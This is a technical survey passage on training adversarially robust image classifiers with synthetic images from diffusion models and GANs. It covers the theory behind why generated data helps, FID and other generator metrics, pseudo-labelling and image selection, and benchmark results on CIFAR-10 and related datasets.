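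*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) reports 59.53 per cent robust accuracy against AutoAttack for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with added photographs. A slightly larger network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone scored 53.1 per cent. Clean accuracy was also higher with the added photographs, at 89.7 per cent compared with 84.9. This is good evidence that a shortage of images limits robust training on CIFAR-10 more than a shortage of labels does. It isn't evidence that generated images would help, because the photographs contained new information about what cats and lorries look like.

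### The objection that a generator adds no information

A generator's output depends only on its training images and random numbers. By the data processing inequality, it can't contain more information about the world than those training images. Generated images therefore seem unable to help a classifier that already has the training images.

This objection can be exactly right in the model above. Suppose a learner has 50 examples, half as many as robust classification needs, each with a million features. It averages them to get $\hat\mu$ and uses $\hat\mu$ in place of $\mu$ to generate a billion new examples. The average of the new examples is $\hat\mu$ again, so the classifier doesn't change and an attacker still fools it almost every time.

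Extra samples can help when the generator has useful assumptions built into it. Suppose the true pattern has the same value throughout each block of four neighbouring features, much as neighbouring pixels tend to match, and the generator's design enforces this. The generator can then average the four noisy values in each block, which reduces the error as much as having 200 examples instead of 50. A classifier trained on its samples becomes robust. The extra knowledge comes from the generator's designer, and if the assumption is wrong, the classifier will learn the wrong pattern.

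Extra samples may also help because a generator produces images that lie between the training images. The network then has to resist attacks around many more points, and it can't do so by memorizing the original images.

New images can help by reducing repetition. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, training uses about 20 million images in total, counting repeats. The network is trained on each image about 400 times if it has only the originals, but about 20 times if it has a million generated images and no originals. It therefore has less opportunity to memorise the attacks on particular images.

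#### Testing the replies

Adversarial training clearly doesn't extract everything useful from the original images, so the objection fails. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on a million images from DDPM, a 2020 diffusion model, and no original images. They labelled the images with an ordinary classifier, and both the classifier and DDPM had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The network reached 58.43 per cent robust accuracy, whereas ten networks trained on the originals averaged 54.44. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar gain with a ResNet-18, which scored 53.1 per cent after training on a million DDPM images and 48.7 after training on the originals.

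Much of this gain must come from better use of the same images. Some outside knowledge probably contributed too, since researchers have spent years refining generators and classifiers on CIFAR-10 and have kept the designs that work.

Less repetition can't be the main explanation. Gowal and colleagues also trained on a million images from BigGAN, an older kind of generator. The network saw each of these images as rarely as it saw the DDPM images, yet its robust accuracy was only 43.34 per cent, 11 points lower than with the original images. New images have to resemble real ones closely, or the network becomes robust on the wrong kind of image.

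Blending images isn't enough either, since Rice and colleagues gained almost nothing from mixup over early stopping. To see why, Gowal and colleagues used the features of an image-recognition network to find the nearest neighbour of each of 10,000 mixup images among 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and the other mixup images. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 90.34 per cent of them and a test image for 3.91 per cent. For DDPM images the shares were 29.29 and 29.17 per cent, so these images were about as close to photographs the generator had never seen as to those it had trained on.

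This comparison also makes wholesale copying unlikely. If every DDPM image had been a copy of a training image, about a fifth would have exactly matched one of the 10,000 training images in the comparison, and the first share would have been much larger than the second. A copying rate of a few per cent could still have gone unnoticed.

The evidence therefore suggests that synthetic images help mainly because the generator's built-in assumptions let it fill in plausible images between its training images, and that less repetition also helps. No experiment here separates the effect of the assumptions from the effect of the filling-in, and one would be hard to design because the assumptions determine which images the generator fills in.

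### How bad can the images be?

Gowal and colleagues also tried a crude generator. For each CIFAR-10 class, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers that capture most of the variation, fitted a Gaussian distribution to these numbers, and sampled 100,000 images from it. The results were blurry patches of colour with roughly the right layout for the class.

They mixed these images with the originals in different proportions and trained a WRN-28-10 on each mixture. Robust accuracy improved at every proportion they tried from 50 to 90 per cent original images per batch, but fell when less than half of the batch was original. The largest gain, 0.93 points at 80 per cent, is about 2.4 times the standard deviation between training runs (0.39 points). It probably overstates the benefit a little because it is the best of several results, but it is unlikely to be pure chance, since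 accuracy also improved at the other proportions in that range.

To explain why such poor images can help, Gowal and colleagues compared two training problems. In the ideal one, images come from the true distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and have correct labels. In the actual one, they come from the generator's distribution $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, and an ordinary classifier labels them. They listed four conditions that, in the right combinations, make the solution of the actual problem as good as the ideal one:

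1. The labelling classifier is correct on every realistic image.
2. The generator's distribution matches the true one exactly.
3. The generator never produces an image that is adversarial to the labelling classifier, meaning one within the attack budget of a realistic image but with a different label.
4. The generator covers the true distribution, so that every region of realistic images has some chance of appearing.

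If generated images are labelled accurately and follow the same distribution as real ones, training on them is the same problem as training on real images, even for a network of limited size. A network of unlimited size doesn't need the distributions to match, because it can fit every generated image, realistic or not, without fitting the others less well. If the generator covers all realistic images and no nearby images have conflicting labels, a network that is perfectly robust on the generated images is also perfectly robust on the real ones. In a network of limited size, unrealistic images use capacity needed for real ones, which would explain the losses when blurry images made up most of the batch.

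The theory doesn't quite fit the experiment that prompted it, because the generator of blurry images fails the coverage condition. Its images vary in only 200 directions, while CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so it has practically no chance of producing most real photographs. Even a nonzero chance would mean little in practice if a million samples were unlikely to include such an image. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gave an earlier version of the conditions, which more sensibly required real images to appear often enough.

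The condition on adversarial images is probably the easiest to satisfy. Ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples near almost every photograph, but Gowal and colleagues point out that random sampling rarely finds them. Even strong attacks that use only a classifier's output need thousands of attempts to find one.

The classifier that labels the generated images can also be far from perfect. A WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images reached 60.73 per cent robust accuracy when the labelling classifier was 95.68 per cent accurate, and 58.15 per cent when it was only 74.47 per cent accurate. A 21-point drop in the classifier's accuracy therefore lowered robust accuracy by less than 3 points.

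Gowal and colleagues tested the effect of network size by treating BigGAN's output as the true data distribution, so that they could sample from it at will. They filled 99 per cent of the training set with blurry Gaussian images and the remaining 1 per cent with BigGAN images from between zero and ten of the ten classes. Larger networks benefited more as the BigGAN images covered more classes. With all ten, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than a ResNet-18. This agrees with the claim that a large network can tolerate bad images as long as some good ones cover every class, though BigGAN images are less varied than photographs and easier to classify robustly.

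### A bound on how robustness transfers

A real generator never matches the true distribution exactly, so it would be useful to know how much robustness a mismatch can cost. Sehwag and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any classifier. They measure robustness by the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong, and they write this as $\mathrm{Rob}(h, D)$ for a classifier $h$ and a distribution $D$. If $\tilde D$ is the generator's distribution, then

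$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic distributions. It is the smallest average distance we can get by pairing real images with synthetic ones of the same class.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. A real image's distance to the nearest misclassified point is at most its distance to its synthetic partner plus the partner's distance to its own nearest misclassified point. The same holds with the real and synthetic images swapped, so the average distance to an error differs between the two sets by at most the distance between their distributions. If the average is 0.6 on synthetic images and the distributions are 0.2 apart, the average on real images lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

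The bound also helps explain why generating more images eventually stops helping. Sehwag and colleagues split the robustness of a classifier trained on synthetic images into three parts: its robustness on the training samples, a drop on new synthetic images, and a further drop on real ones. More samples reduce the first drop but don't change the distance between the synthetic and real distributions, which bounds the second. Mixing in real data lowers that bound, but only in proportion to its share of the mixture, so 20 per cent real data lowers it by a fifth.

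This theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to deep networks. But it requires both distributions to contain each class equally often and the synthetic images to have correct labels. Sehwag and colleagues checked it on ten artificial classes with Gaussian features, where they could calculate a slightly looser version of the bound. The measured differences stayed below this looser bound.

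The bound is much less informative for photographs. An $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is usually about 0.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful unless the two distributions are considerably closer than that. The distance between them is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions, so the theorem gives no practical figure for DDPM or any other image generator. Sehwag and colleagues also proved that for any given classifier, some generator reaches the bound exactly, although training might do much better than this worst case.

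### Why adversarial training can raise clean error

Extra images may also recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. In the alternating-stripes toy example of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), robustness and accuracy conflict no matter how much data there is. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, studied a conflict caused by too little data. They asked how training on altered but correctly labeled examples could increase clean error.

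The setting is linear regression with more weights than examples, where the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the data. Take two features, $x_1$ with variance 1 and $x_2$ with variance 10, and let the correct answer be $2x_1$. With no data on either feature, both weights are 0 and the average squared error is 4. Now add one correct example, with both features equal to 1 and the answer 2. The smallest weights that fit it are 1 and 1. The first weight is now closer to its correct value of 2, but the second should be 0, and because it multiplies the feature with the larger variance, the error rises to $1 + 10 = 11$.

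Unlabelled examples prevent this by showing which features vary most. The learner can then choose weights that fit the added example while changing the ordinary model's predictions on typical inputs as little as possible. These weights are about 1.82 and 0.18, and the error is only 0.36. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in linear regression with noiseless labels, robust training with pseudo-labels on enough unlabelled data never produces a model with a higher clean error than the ordinary one.

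Deep networks don't satisfy these assumptions, since they are not linear and the labels of photographs contain some noise. The unlabelled examples must also come from the true distribution. A generator would have to use the same limited training set to learn how much each feature varies, and if it got this wrong, the protection would disappear.

An experiment by Sehwag and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in deep networks. They trained ResNet-18s, with and without attacks, on 2,000 to 10 million images from StyleGAN, another older generator. The difference in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added images. It almost vanished when the task was only to tell cars from lorries, but not with all ten classes. They used only four attack steps in training, so a stronger attack might have reduced clean accuracy more.

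#### When more data leaves the conflict in place

Even unlimited data can't remove every conflict. Consider two Gaussian classes again, with $\sigma = 1$, one strong feature with a mean of 2, and 25 weak features with means of 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can completely cancel the weak features, so the most robust linear classifier ignores them. The best ordinary classifier uses them all. Their error rates, with both classifiers knowing the distribution perfectly, are:

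| Linear classifier | Error, no attack | Error, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean accuracy | 0.2% | 12.9% |
| Best for robust accuracy | 2.3% | 5.5% |

More samples could even widen the difference in clean accuracy in a case like this, because the ordinary classifier needs data to learn its weak features, which the robust one doesn't use. The title of *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) describes this possibility.

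The same conflict affects which synthetic images are best. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) analyses two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a generator whose class means can differ from these. When synthetic examples are plentiful, clean error is lowest if the generator's means lie in the direction of $\mu$, while robust error is lowest if they lie in the direction of $\mu - \epsilon\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Subtracting $\epsilon\mathbf{1}$ reduces every feature by the budget $\epsilon$, which removes the weak features in the example above. Both errors fall further if the generator places the two classes further apart than the real ones.

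In Gowal and colleagues' theory, an exact copy of the true distribution is enough, but it isn't always the best choice. Ouyang and colleagues' proof covers linear classifiers and two symmetrical classes, so for deep networks it only gives a reason to test whether more distinct images work better.

### Why robust training gains more from unlabelled data

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness*, asked why additional inputs help adversarial training more than ordinary training. According to the summary of their answer in Xing (2023), *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, ordinary training only has to learn how the output depends on the input, whereas a robust model also depends on how the inputs are distributed.

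Linear regression shows the reason. Let $\theta_0$ be the true weights, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $v$ its average squared error without an attack. If the attacker can move an input by an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon$, the expected squared error becomes

$$v + 2c_0\,\epsilon\|\theta\|\sqrt{v} + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|^2, \qquad c_0=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8$$

Without an attack, the best choice is $\theta_0$ regardless of how the features vary. With an attack, large weights increase the error, and the best choice becomes $(\Sigma + \alpha I)^{-1}\Sigma\theta_0$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ depends on the attack. If the features are independent with variances 1 and 10, and $\alpha = 1$, the best choice halves the first weight and reduces the second by about a tenth. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate these variances.

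The 2022 analysis assumes many more labelled examples than features. Xing considered the harder case where the two are comparable. The learner first fits an ordinary model to the labelled examples, with a penalty on large weights. It then uses this model to predict answers for an unlimited supply of new inputs and trains adversarially on only this new data. In simulations with 100 labelled examples, this worked better than adversarial training on the labelled examples once the number of features was large compared with 100.

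The most accurate first model did not produce the best final robust model. With 50 examples and 200 features, the first model's clean error was lowest with a penalty close to zero, but the final robust model did best when the first model's penalty was about 1 at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and about 3 at $\epsilon = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Gowal and colleagues found that a more accurate labeller always helped. The results are compatible because a regression model's numerical outputs pass on the size of its weights to the model trained on them, while class labels alone pass on much less.

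Xing assumes that the new inputs come from the true distribution, so the theorem covers real unlabelled data and samples from a perfect generator. It doesn't show how a generator fitted to the same few examples could come close enough to that distribution to be useful, which is what the no-information objection questions.

*Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis to two-layer neural networks. As before, the first stage has few labelled examples and the second has many more examples than features. The paper allows attacks of moderate strength, whereas most earlier theory required them to be vanishingly weak. Its main finding is that such a network predicts about as well as a linear model with a particular penalty on large weights. Deep image classifiers do far better than linear models on photographs, so the theorem probably leaves out much of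 what those classifiers learn from extra images.

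## Making the images: generator, labels and selection

In the usual procedure for making synthetic images, described by Gowal and colleagues, researchers train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training set, sample images from the generator, and label them with the classifier. Many researchers then discard some of the images before adversarial training. These choices can greatly affect robust accuracy. For example, two generators trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images can lead to robust accuracies more than 20 points apart.

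### How a diffusion model samples an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its training takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $z$. At noise level $t$ the mixture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so the image gradually disappears. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the prediction $\hat z$ and the true $z$.

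To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards. The simplest version is DDIM, a faster way of sampling from a trained DDPM, which Ouyang and colleagues used in some of their experiments. Each step first estimates the clean image and then moves to a less noisy level $s$:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat z}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat z$$

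Suppose a pixel value is 1.1 at a level where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.36$, and the network predicts a noise value of 1. The estimate of the clean pixel is $(1.1 - 0.8)/0.6 = 0.5$. If the next level has $\bar\alpha_s = 0.64$, the new value is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.0$. The network then predicts the noise again from the slightly cleaner picture.

The sampler can't produce the clean image in one step because many images could have led to the same heavily noised one, and the first estimate is a blurry average of them. The original DDPM sampler goes through every noise level and adds a little fresh noise at each one. DDIM adds none and can skip levels. EDM, the 2022 model, chooses its noise levels more carefully and uses Heun's method, which estimates the direction at the start and end of each step and averages the two. A Heun step takes about twice as long as a DDIM step but is more accurate.

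#### What sampling costs

Older generators such as generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce an image in a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues say that DDPM is usually about 1,000 times slower than a GAN, and they estimate that generating the 100 million DDPM images in Gowal and colleagues' largest experiments took more than 99 GPU-days.

EDM needs only about 20 sampling steps to generate an image. Wang and colleagues generated 5 million CIFAR-10 images in 10.9 hours on four A100 GPUs. On the same hardware, one epoch of adversarially training a WRN-28-10 took 3.45 minutes, so a 400-epoch run takes about 23 hours. At these rates, generating 50 million images would take about 109 hours, slightly longer than the 1,600-epoch training run that used that many. But the images need to be generated only once, because other researchers can train on them too. Huang and colleagues, for example, used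 the sets that Wang and colleagues released.

### How FID works and what it misses

Researchers usually judge a generator by its Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, they pass real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to recognise photographs, and record 2,048 features of each image from one of its last layers. They then calculate the mean $m$ and covariance $S$ of these features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

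$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(S_r + S_g - 2(S_rS_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the FID is $0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$. Wang and colleagues computed FID from 50,000 generated images and the original training images.

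A low FID doesn't guarantee useful images. As Gowal and colleagues point out, a generator that memorised its training set would have an almost perfect score but add nothing new. FID also ignores labels, so mislabelling the images would not change it.

Gowal and colleagues therefore added two measures. The first, which they also applied to mixup, uses the Inception features to find each generated image's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other generated images. With an ideal generator, a third of these neighbours would come from each set. The second counts how many different test images are the closest test image to at least one generated image, which roughly measures how much of the real variety the generator covers. Even real training images cover only 52.27 per cent of the test set by this count.

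### Diffusion models against older generators

Gowal and colleagues compared DDPM with two GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, and with VDVAE, which learns to compress images into a code and reconstruct them from it. All four were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They generated a million images with each model, mixed them with the originals in the proportion that worked best, and trained a WRN-28-10 on the mixture. Without synthetic images, the same network averaged 54.44 per cent robust accuracy.

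| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour is another generated image (%) | Test images covered (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89 | 33.76 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22 | 39.06 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65 | 48.29 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54 | 49.10 | 60.73 |

StyleGAN2 has the better FID, but DDPM gives 2.56 points more robust accuracy. The neighbour measures rank all four generators correctly by robust accuracy, although StyleGAN2 and DDPM seem to differ too little on them to explain that gap. At each generator's best mixture for clean accuracy, StyleGAN2 images raised it by 3.45 points, DDPM images by 2.05 and BigGAN images by 1.27, while VDVAE images gave no improvement.

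A lack of variety shows most clearly when a classifier trains only on generated images. After training on a million BigGAN images, a WRN-28-10 had robust accuracy 51.61 points higher on new BigGAN images than on real test images. With DDPM images, the difference was 5.74 points. The BigGAN classifier was very robust on a narrow set of images that included too little of what real photographs contain. These differences compare two kinds of test image, so they aren't the robust generalisation gap.

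Sehwag and colleagues compared DDPM with six GANs by training a ResNet-18 on a million images from each generator, without any real images. The robust accuracies below are for the real CIFAR-10 test set.

| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1 |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0 |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5 |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6 |
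| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7 |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4 |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4 |

FID is a poor guide to robust accuracy here. WGAN-ALP has the worst FID of the GANs but ranks third in robust accuracy, and DiffBigGAN ranks last despite a fairly good FID. On average, a GAN's rank by FID differs from its rank by robust accuracy by 1.7 places.

ARC, Sehwag and colleagues' own measure, ranks the generators in exactly the right order. It uses a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell real images from generated ones. Without attacks, even a small discriminator is almost always right for all of these generators, so its accuracy doesn't help to choose between them. Sehwag and colleagues trained discriminators against attacks of increasing size. If real and generated images are close together, a small attack makes them indistinguishable, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent.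 ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50 per cent line. For example, if accuracy falls in a straight line from 100 to 50 per cent as the attack grows from 0 to 0.4, ARC is 0.1.

They also proved that the conditional Wasserstein distance, which limits how much robustness can be lost between synthetic and real images, is at least four times ARC. A high ARC therefore proves that the two sets are far apart, but a low one doesn't prove that they are close. ARC also takes a lot of compute, because each attack size requires its own adversarially trained discriminator. Six of the seven generators are GANs, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well ARC would rank one diffusion model against another.

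The advantage of diffusion models over GANs varies. When Sehwag and colleagues added synthetic images to real ones for a WRN-34-10, StyleGAN images lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.1 to 52.5 per cent, while DDPM images raised it to 60.6. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the best GAN raised robust accuracy from 60.2 to 63.1 per cent, almost as much as DDPM, which raised it to 63.4. Gowal and colleagues had found a clear gain from StyleGAN2 on CIFAR-10, probably in part because they tuned the share of original images separately for each generator.

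### From DDPM to EDM

DDPM was the standard generator until 2023, when Wang and colleagues replaced it with EDM. This improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 3.17 to 1.97 for images generated without class labels. People can't tell the two models' images apart, so it was unclear whether a classifier would benefit from the change.

Clean and robust accuracy were both higher with EDM images than with DDPM images. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10 on a million DDPM images for 800 epochs and reached 87.33 per cent clean and 60.73 per cent robust accuracy. With a million EDM images and the same number of epochs, Wang and colleagues reached 91.43 and 63.96 per cent. Their shorter run of 400 epochs matched the 63.38 per cent robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues had reached with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs.

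This comparison overstates the effect of the generator, because Wang and colleagues also changed the labelling and selection of the images and dropped CutMix. In a smaller experiment, they isolated the effect of the sampler by using two samplers with the same trained diffusion model. Each took slightly under four hours to generate 5 million images. Switching from the DDIM sampler to the EDM sampler lowered FID from 10.06 to 2.98, and raised robust accuracy from 60.53 to 61.46 per cent and clean accuracy from 86.97 to 88.09 per cent.

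A large improvement in FID doesn't always bring a large gain in robustness. On SVHN, the FID fell from 4.89 with DDPM to 1.39 with EDM, but robust accuracy with a million images rose only from 61.09 to 61.85 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the FID fell by a similar amount, from 5.58 to 2.09, and robust accuracy rose from 32.06 to 35.65 per cent, even though the EDM run was half as long.

### How many sampling steps are enough

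Wang and colleagues also varied the number of EDM steps on CIFAR-10. In each run, they trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on a million images from either a class-conditional model, which takes the desired class as input, or an unconditional one. The robust accuracies below are against AutoAttack, and the hours are for generating 5 million class-conditional images.

| Steps | Hours | FID, conditional | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | FID, unconditional | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
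|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 35.54 | 88.92 | about 58 | 37.78 | 88.00 | about 57 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.48 | 90.96 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 89.40 | 61.92 |
| 15 | 8.1 | 1.85 | 91.05 | 63.24 | 2.00 | 89.36 | 62.31 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 1.82 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 89.76 | 62.45 |
| 30 | 16.5 | 1.86 | 91.10 | 63.25 | 1.99 | 89.52 | 62.33 |
| 40 | 22.0 | 1.88 | 91.03 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 89.44 | 62.24 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten sampling steps. Going from five steps to ten adds about 5 points of robust accuracy. Going from ten to 20 adds only half a point but doubles the sampling time. Wang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.12 points between training runs, so the differences between 15, 20 and 30 steps could easily be chance.

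Wang and colleagues concluded that images with a low FID lead to higher clean and robust accuracy, which seems to contradict Sehwag and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues compared only images from diffusion models. As the FID of their unconditional images, including those from the sampler experiment, fell from 38 to 10, 3 and 2, robust accuracy rose from about 57 per cent to about 60.5, 61.5 and 62.5 per cent. FID therefore seems to work reasonably well for tuning one kind of generator and badly for choosing between kinds. For example, the five-step EDM images led to about the same robust accuracy as StyleGAN2 images, whose FID of 2.57 is far better, although the training recipes differed somewhat.

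### Labels

An unconditional generator produces images without labels, so an ordinary classifier has to assign pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues labeled each image with the class their ordinary WRN-28-10 was most confident in. With a class-conditional generator, they could use the requested class as the label.

At 20 steps, class-conditional images led to 63.35 per cent robust accuracy and 91.12 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 62.45 and 89.76 per cent for pseudo-labelled images. Both differences are several times larger than the variation between runs. Better labels can't explain all of the improvement, because the class-conditional generator also makes slightly more realistic images, but realism probably explains less of it than the labels do. Class-conditional images made with only ten steps have a worse FID than the unconditional, pseudo-labelled images made with 20 (2.48 compared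 with 1.96), yet they lead to higher clean and robust accuracy.

Wrong labels may do more harm to larger networks. When Gowal and colleagues switched to a much less accurate labeller, a WRN-28-10 lost less than 3 points of robust accuracy, but a WRN-70-16 lost 3.75, from 63.58 to 59.83 per cent. Larger networks may memorise more of the wrong labels because they have more capacity, but two networks aren't enough to establish this.

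Labels also matter more on datasets with many classes. The ordinary classifier that Gowal and colleagues used for pseudo-labels was 96.54 per cent accurate on SVHN but only 79.98 per cent on CIFAR-100, so about one in five CIFAR-100 pseudo-labels could be wrong. Class-conditional generation avoids these errors, which may explain some of the large gain from EDM on CIFAR-100. However, its labels can still be wrong when the generator produces an image that doesn't show the intended class.

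### Choosing which images to keep

#### Keeping the most confident fifth

For their sets of a million CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million, scored each with the ordinary classifier and kept the top 20 per cent in each class. Carmon and colleagues had used a similar procedure to select real photographs. An image with a high score shows its class clearly, so the filter removes malformed pictures and those that are ambiguous between two classes. But it also removes unusual pictures that might be necessary for training a robust classifier.

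Gowal and colleagues' figures suggest that both effects occur. The same kind of filter improved the FID of VDVAE's images from 36.88 to 26.44 but worsened BigGAN's from 11.07 to 13.78. VDVAE makes many poor images, so removing them helps. BigGAN's images already vary too little, and choosing the most typical ones probably reduces the variety further.

The filter makes sense when a researcher wants a small set. It is less useful when a larger set has already been generated, because Wang and colleagues got better results from 5 million unfiltered images than from the filtered million. With the same network and length of training, robust accuracy was 64.05 per cent with the unfiltered images and 63.35 per cent with the filtered ones, and clean accuracy was practically equal. The researchers did not filter any set larger than a million. A direct test of the filter would compare the selected million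 with a random million from the same 5 million.

Sehwag and colleagues used the discriminators from ARC to score how close each generated image is to real ones, and preferred the closest. Compared with random sampling, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 0.5 points under one of the two kinds of attack budget and 0.2 under the other.

#### Contrastive guidance

Ouyang and colleagues tried to generate more useful images from the start instead of discarding some afterwards. Their theory for two Gaussian classes favours synthetic classes that lie further apart than the real ones. In a simulation with few samples, moving the synthetic class means 50 per cent further apart raised robust accuracy from 65.6 to 76.0 per cent, but with more samples the gain was only from 82.4 to 83.4 per cent.

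For images, they changed the noise prediction at every sampling step from $\hat z$ to $\hat z + \lambda\nabla\ell$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. One version of the contrastive loss $\ell$ is

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{f(a)\cdot f(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq a} e^{f(a)\cdot f(k)/\tau}}$$

Here $f$ turns an image into a list of features, $a$ is the image being generated, and $p$ is an image that it should resemble. The sum covers the other images in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. The loss is small when $a$ is close to $p$ and far from the rest. It doesn't use classes, so it also pushes apart images of the same class. Another version is meant to correct this by concentrating on similar images that probably belong to different classes.

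Ouyang and colleagues then trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with three runs for each setting. Without synthetic images, the network reached 81.98 per cent clean accuracy and 50.42 per cent robust accuracy against AutoAttack.

| Sampler and number of images | Clean, unguided | Clean, guided | Robust, unguided | Robust, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 50,000 | 84.05 | 83.66 | 56.29 | 56.60 |
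| DDIM, 200,000 | 84.86 | 85.71 | 57.83 | 58.24 |
| DDIM, 1 million | 85.73 | 86.30 | 59.85 | 59.99 |
| DDPM, 50,000 | 84.84 | 84.70 | 56.30 | 56.18 |
| DDPM, 200,000 | 85.23 | 85.61 | 58.28 | 58.62 |
| DDPM, 1 million | 86.86 | 86.30 | 59.03 | 59.74 |

The guidance raised robust accuracy in five of the six settings, by at most 0.71 points, and lowered clean accuracy in three. It was slightly worse with 50,000 DDPM images, although Ouyang and colleagues describe the method as better with every number of images. The unguided images had already raised robust accuracy by 6 to 9 points, so guidance is a small refinement. Guidance also sometimes changed which class an image showed, compared with the unguided image generated from the same noise. Pseudo-labelling afterwards can correct for this, but with class-conditional generation the image would keep the wrong label.

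#### Pruning large sets

Scoring every image can take a lot of compute when there are tens of millions of them. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) calculate importance scores for a small set of images and extrapolate them to a larger set. They report that this can shrink the dataset efficiently while maintaining robustness.

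Deciding which images are unimportant is harder. *PUMA* (2024), which proposes pruning by margin, tests two simple rules. Removing the easiest images works poorly in adversarial training. Removing the hardest, as earlier work recommended, stops helping once the dataset is large enough. That second rule also requires counting how often the network classifies each image correctly during training, which isn't feasible with millions of generated images.

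In Wang and colleagues' recipe, an epoch on CIFAR-10 always contains 50,000 images, whether the synthetic set has 1 million or 50 million. Pruning half of the set therefore reduces storage, but it shortens training only if the network can reach the same accuracy in fewer epochs.

### How much depends on image quality

Realism explains only part of why synthetic images improve robust accuracy. Without synthetic images, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 54.37 per cent robust accuracy at its best checkpoint. Class-conditional images made with five sampling steps, with an FID above 35, raised this to about 58 per cent, and the best images raised it to 63.35 per cent. The visibly poor images therefore gave more than a third of the improvement that the best images gave.

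Huang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the trained classifiers' internal features. They measured classification dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in those features that a network needs to classify images well. They found that training on synthetic images leads to low-rank features, meaning that the network relies on few such directions, and that these features generalise well to new images. A network restricted to a few widely shared features has less room to memorise details of individual images, so this result fits the memorisation account of robust overfitting. This correlation doesn't show, however, that the low rank causes the robustness.

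They also used the diffusion model directly during adversarial training. They added a loss that trains the classifier to match its features for an attacked image to those a frozen diffusion model computes for the original image with noise added. On CIFAR-10, the frozen model was the same EDM that had generated the synthetic images. The added loss improved clean and robust accuracy beyond what the synthetic images alone achieved, and the resulting features were not necessarily low-rank. The generator therefore contains useful information that a classifier doesn't fully learn from its images, and making those images more realistic may not be the best way to transfer it.

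### Signs of a bad set of images

FID reveals only some of the ways in which this stage can fail.

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Too few sampling steps | FID falls sharply when the sampler takes more steps. The number needed depends on the dataset: with EDM on SVHN, FID is 125.8 after five steps, 5.5 after ten and 1.4 after 20. |
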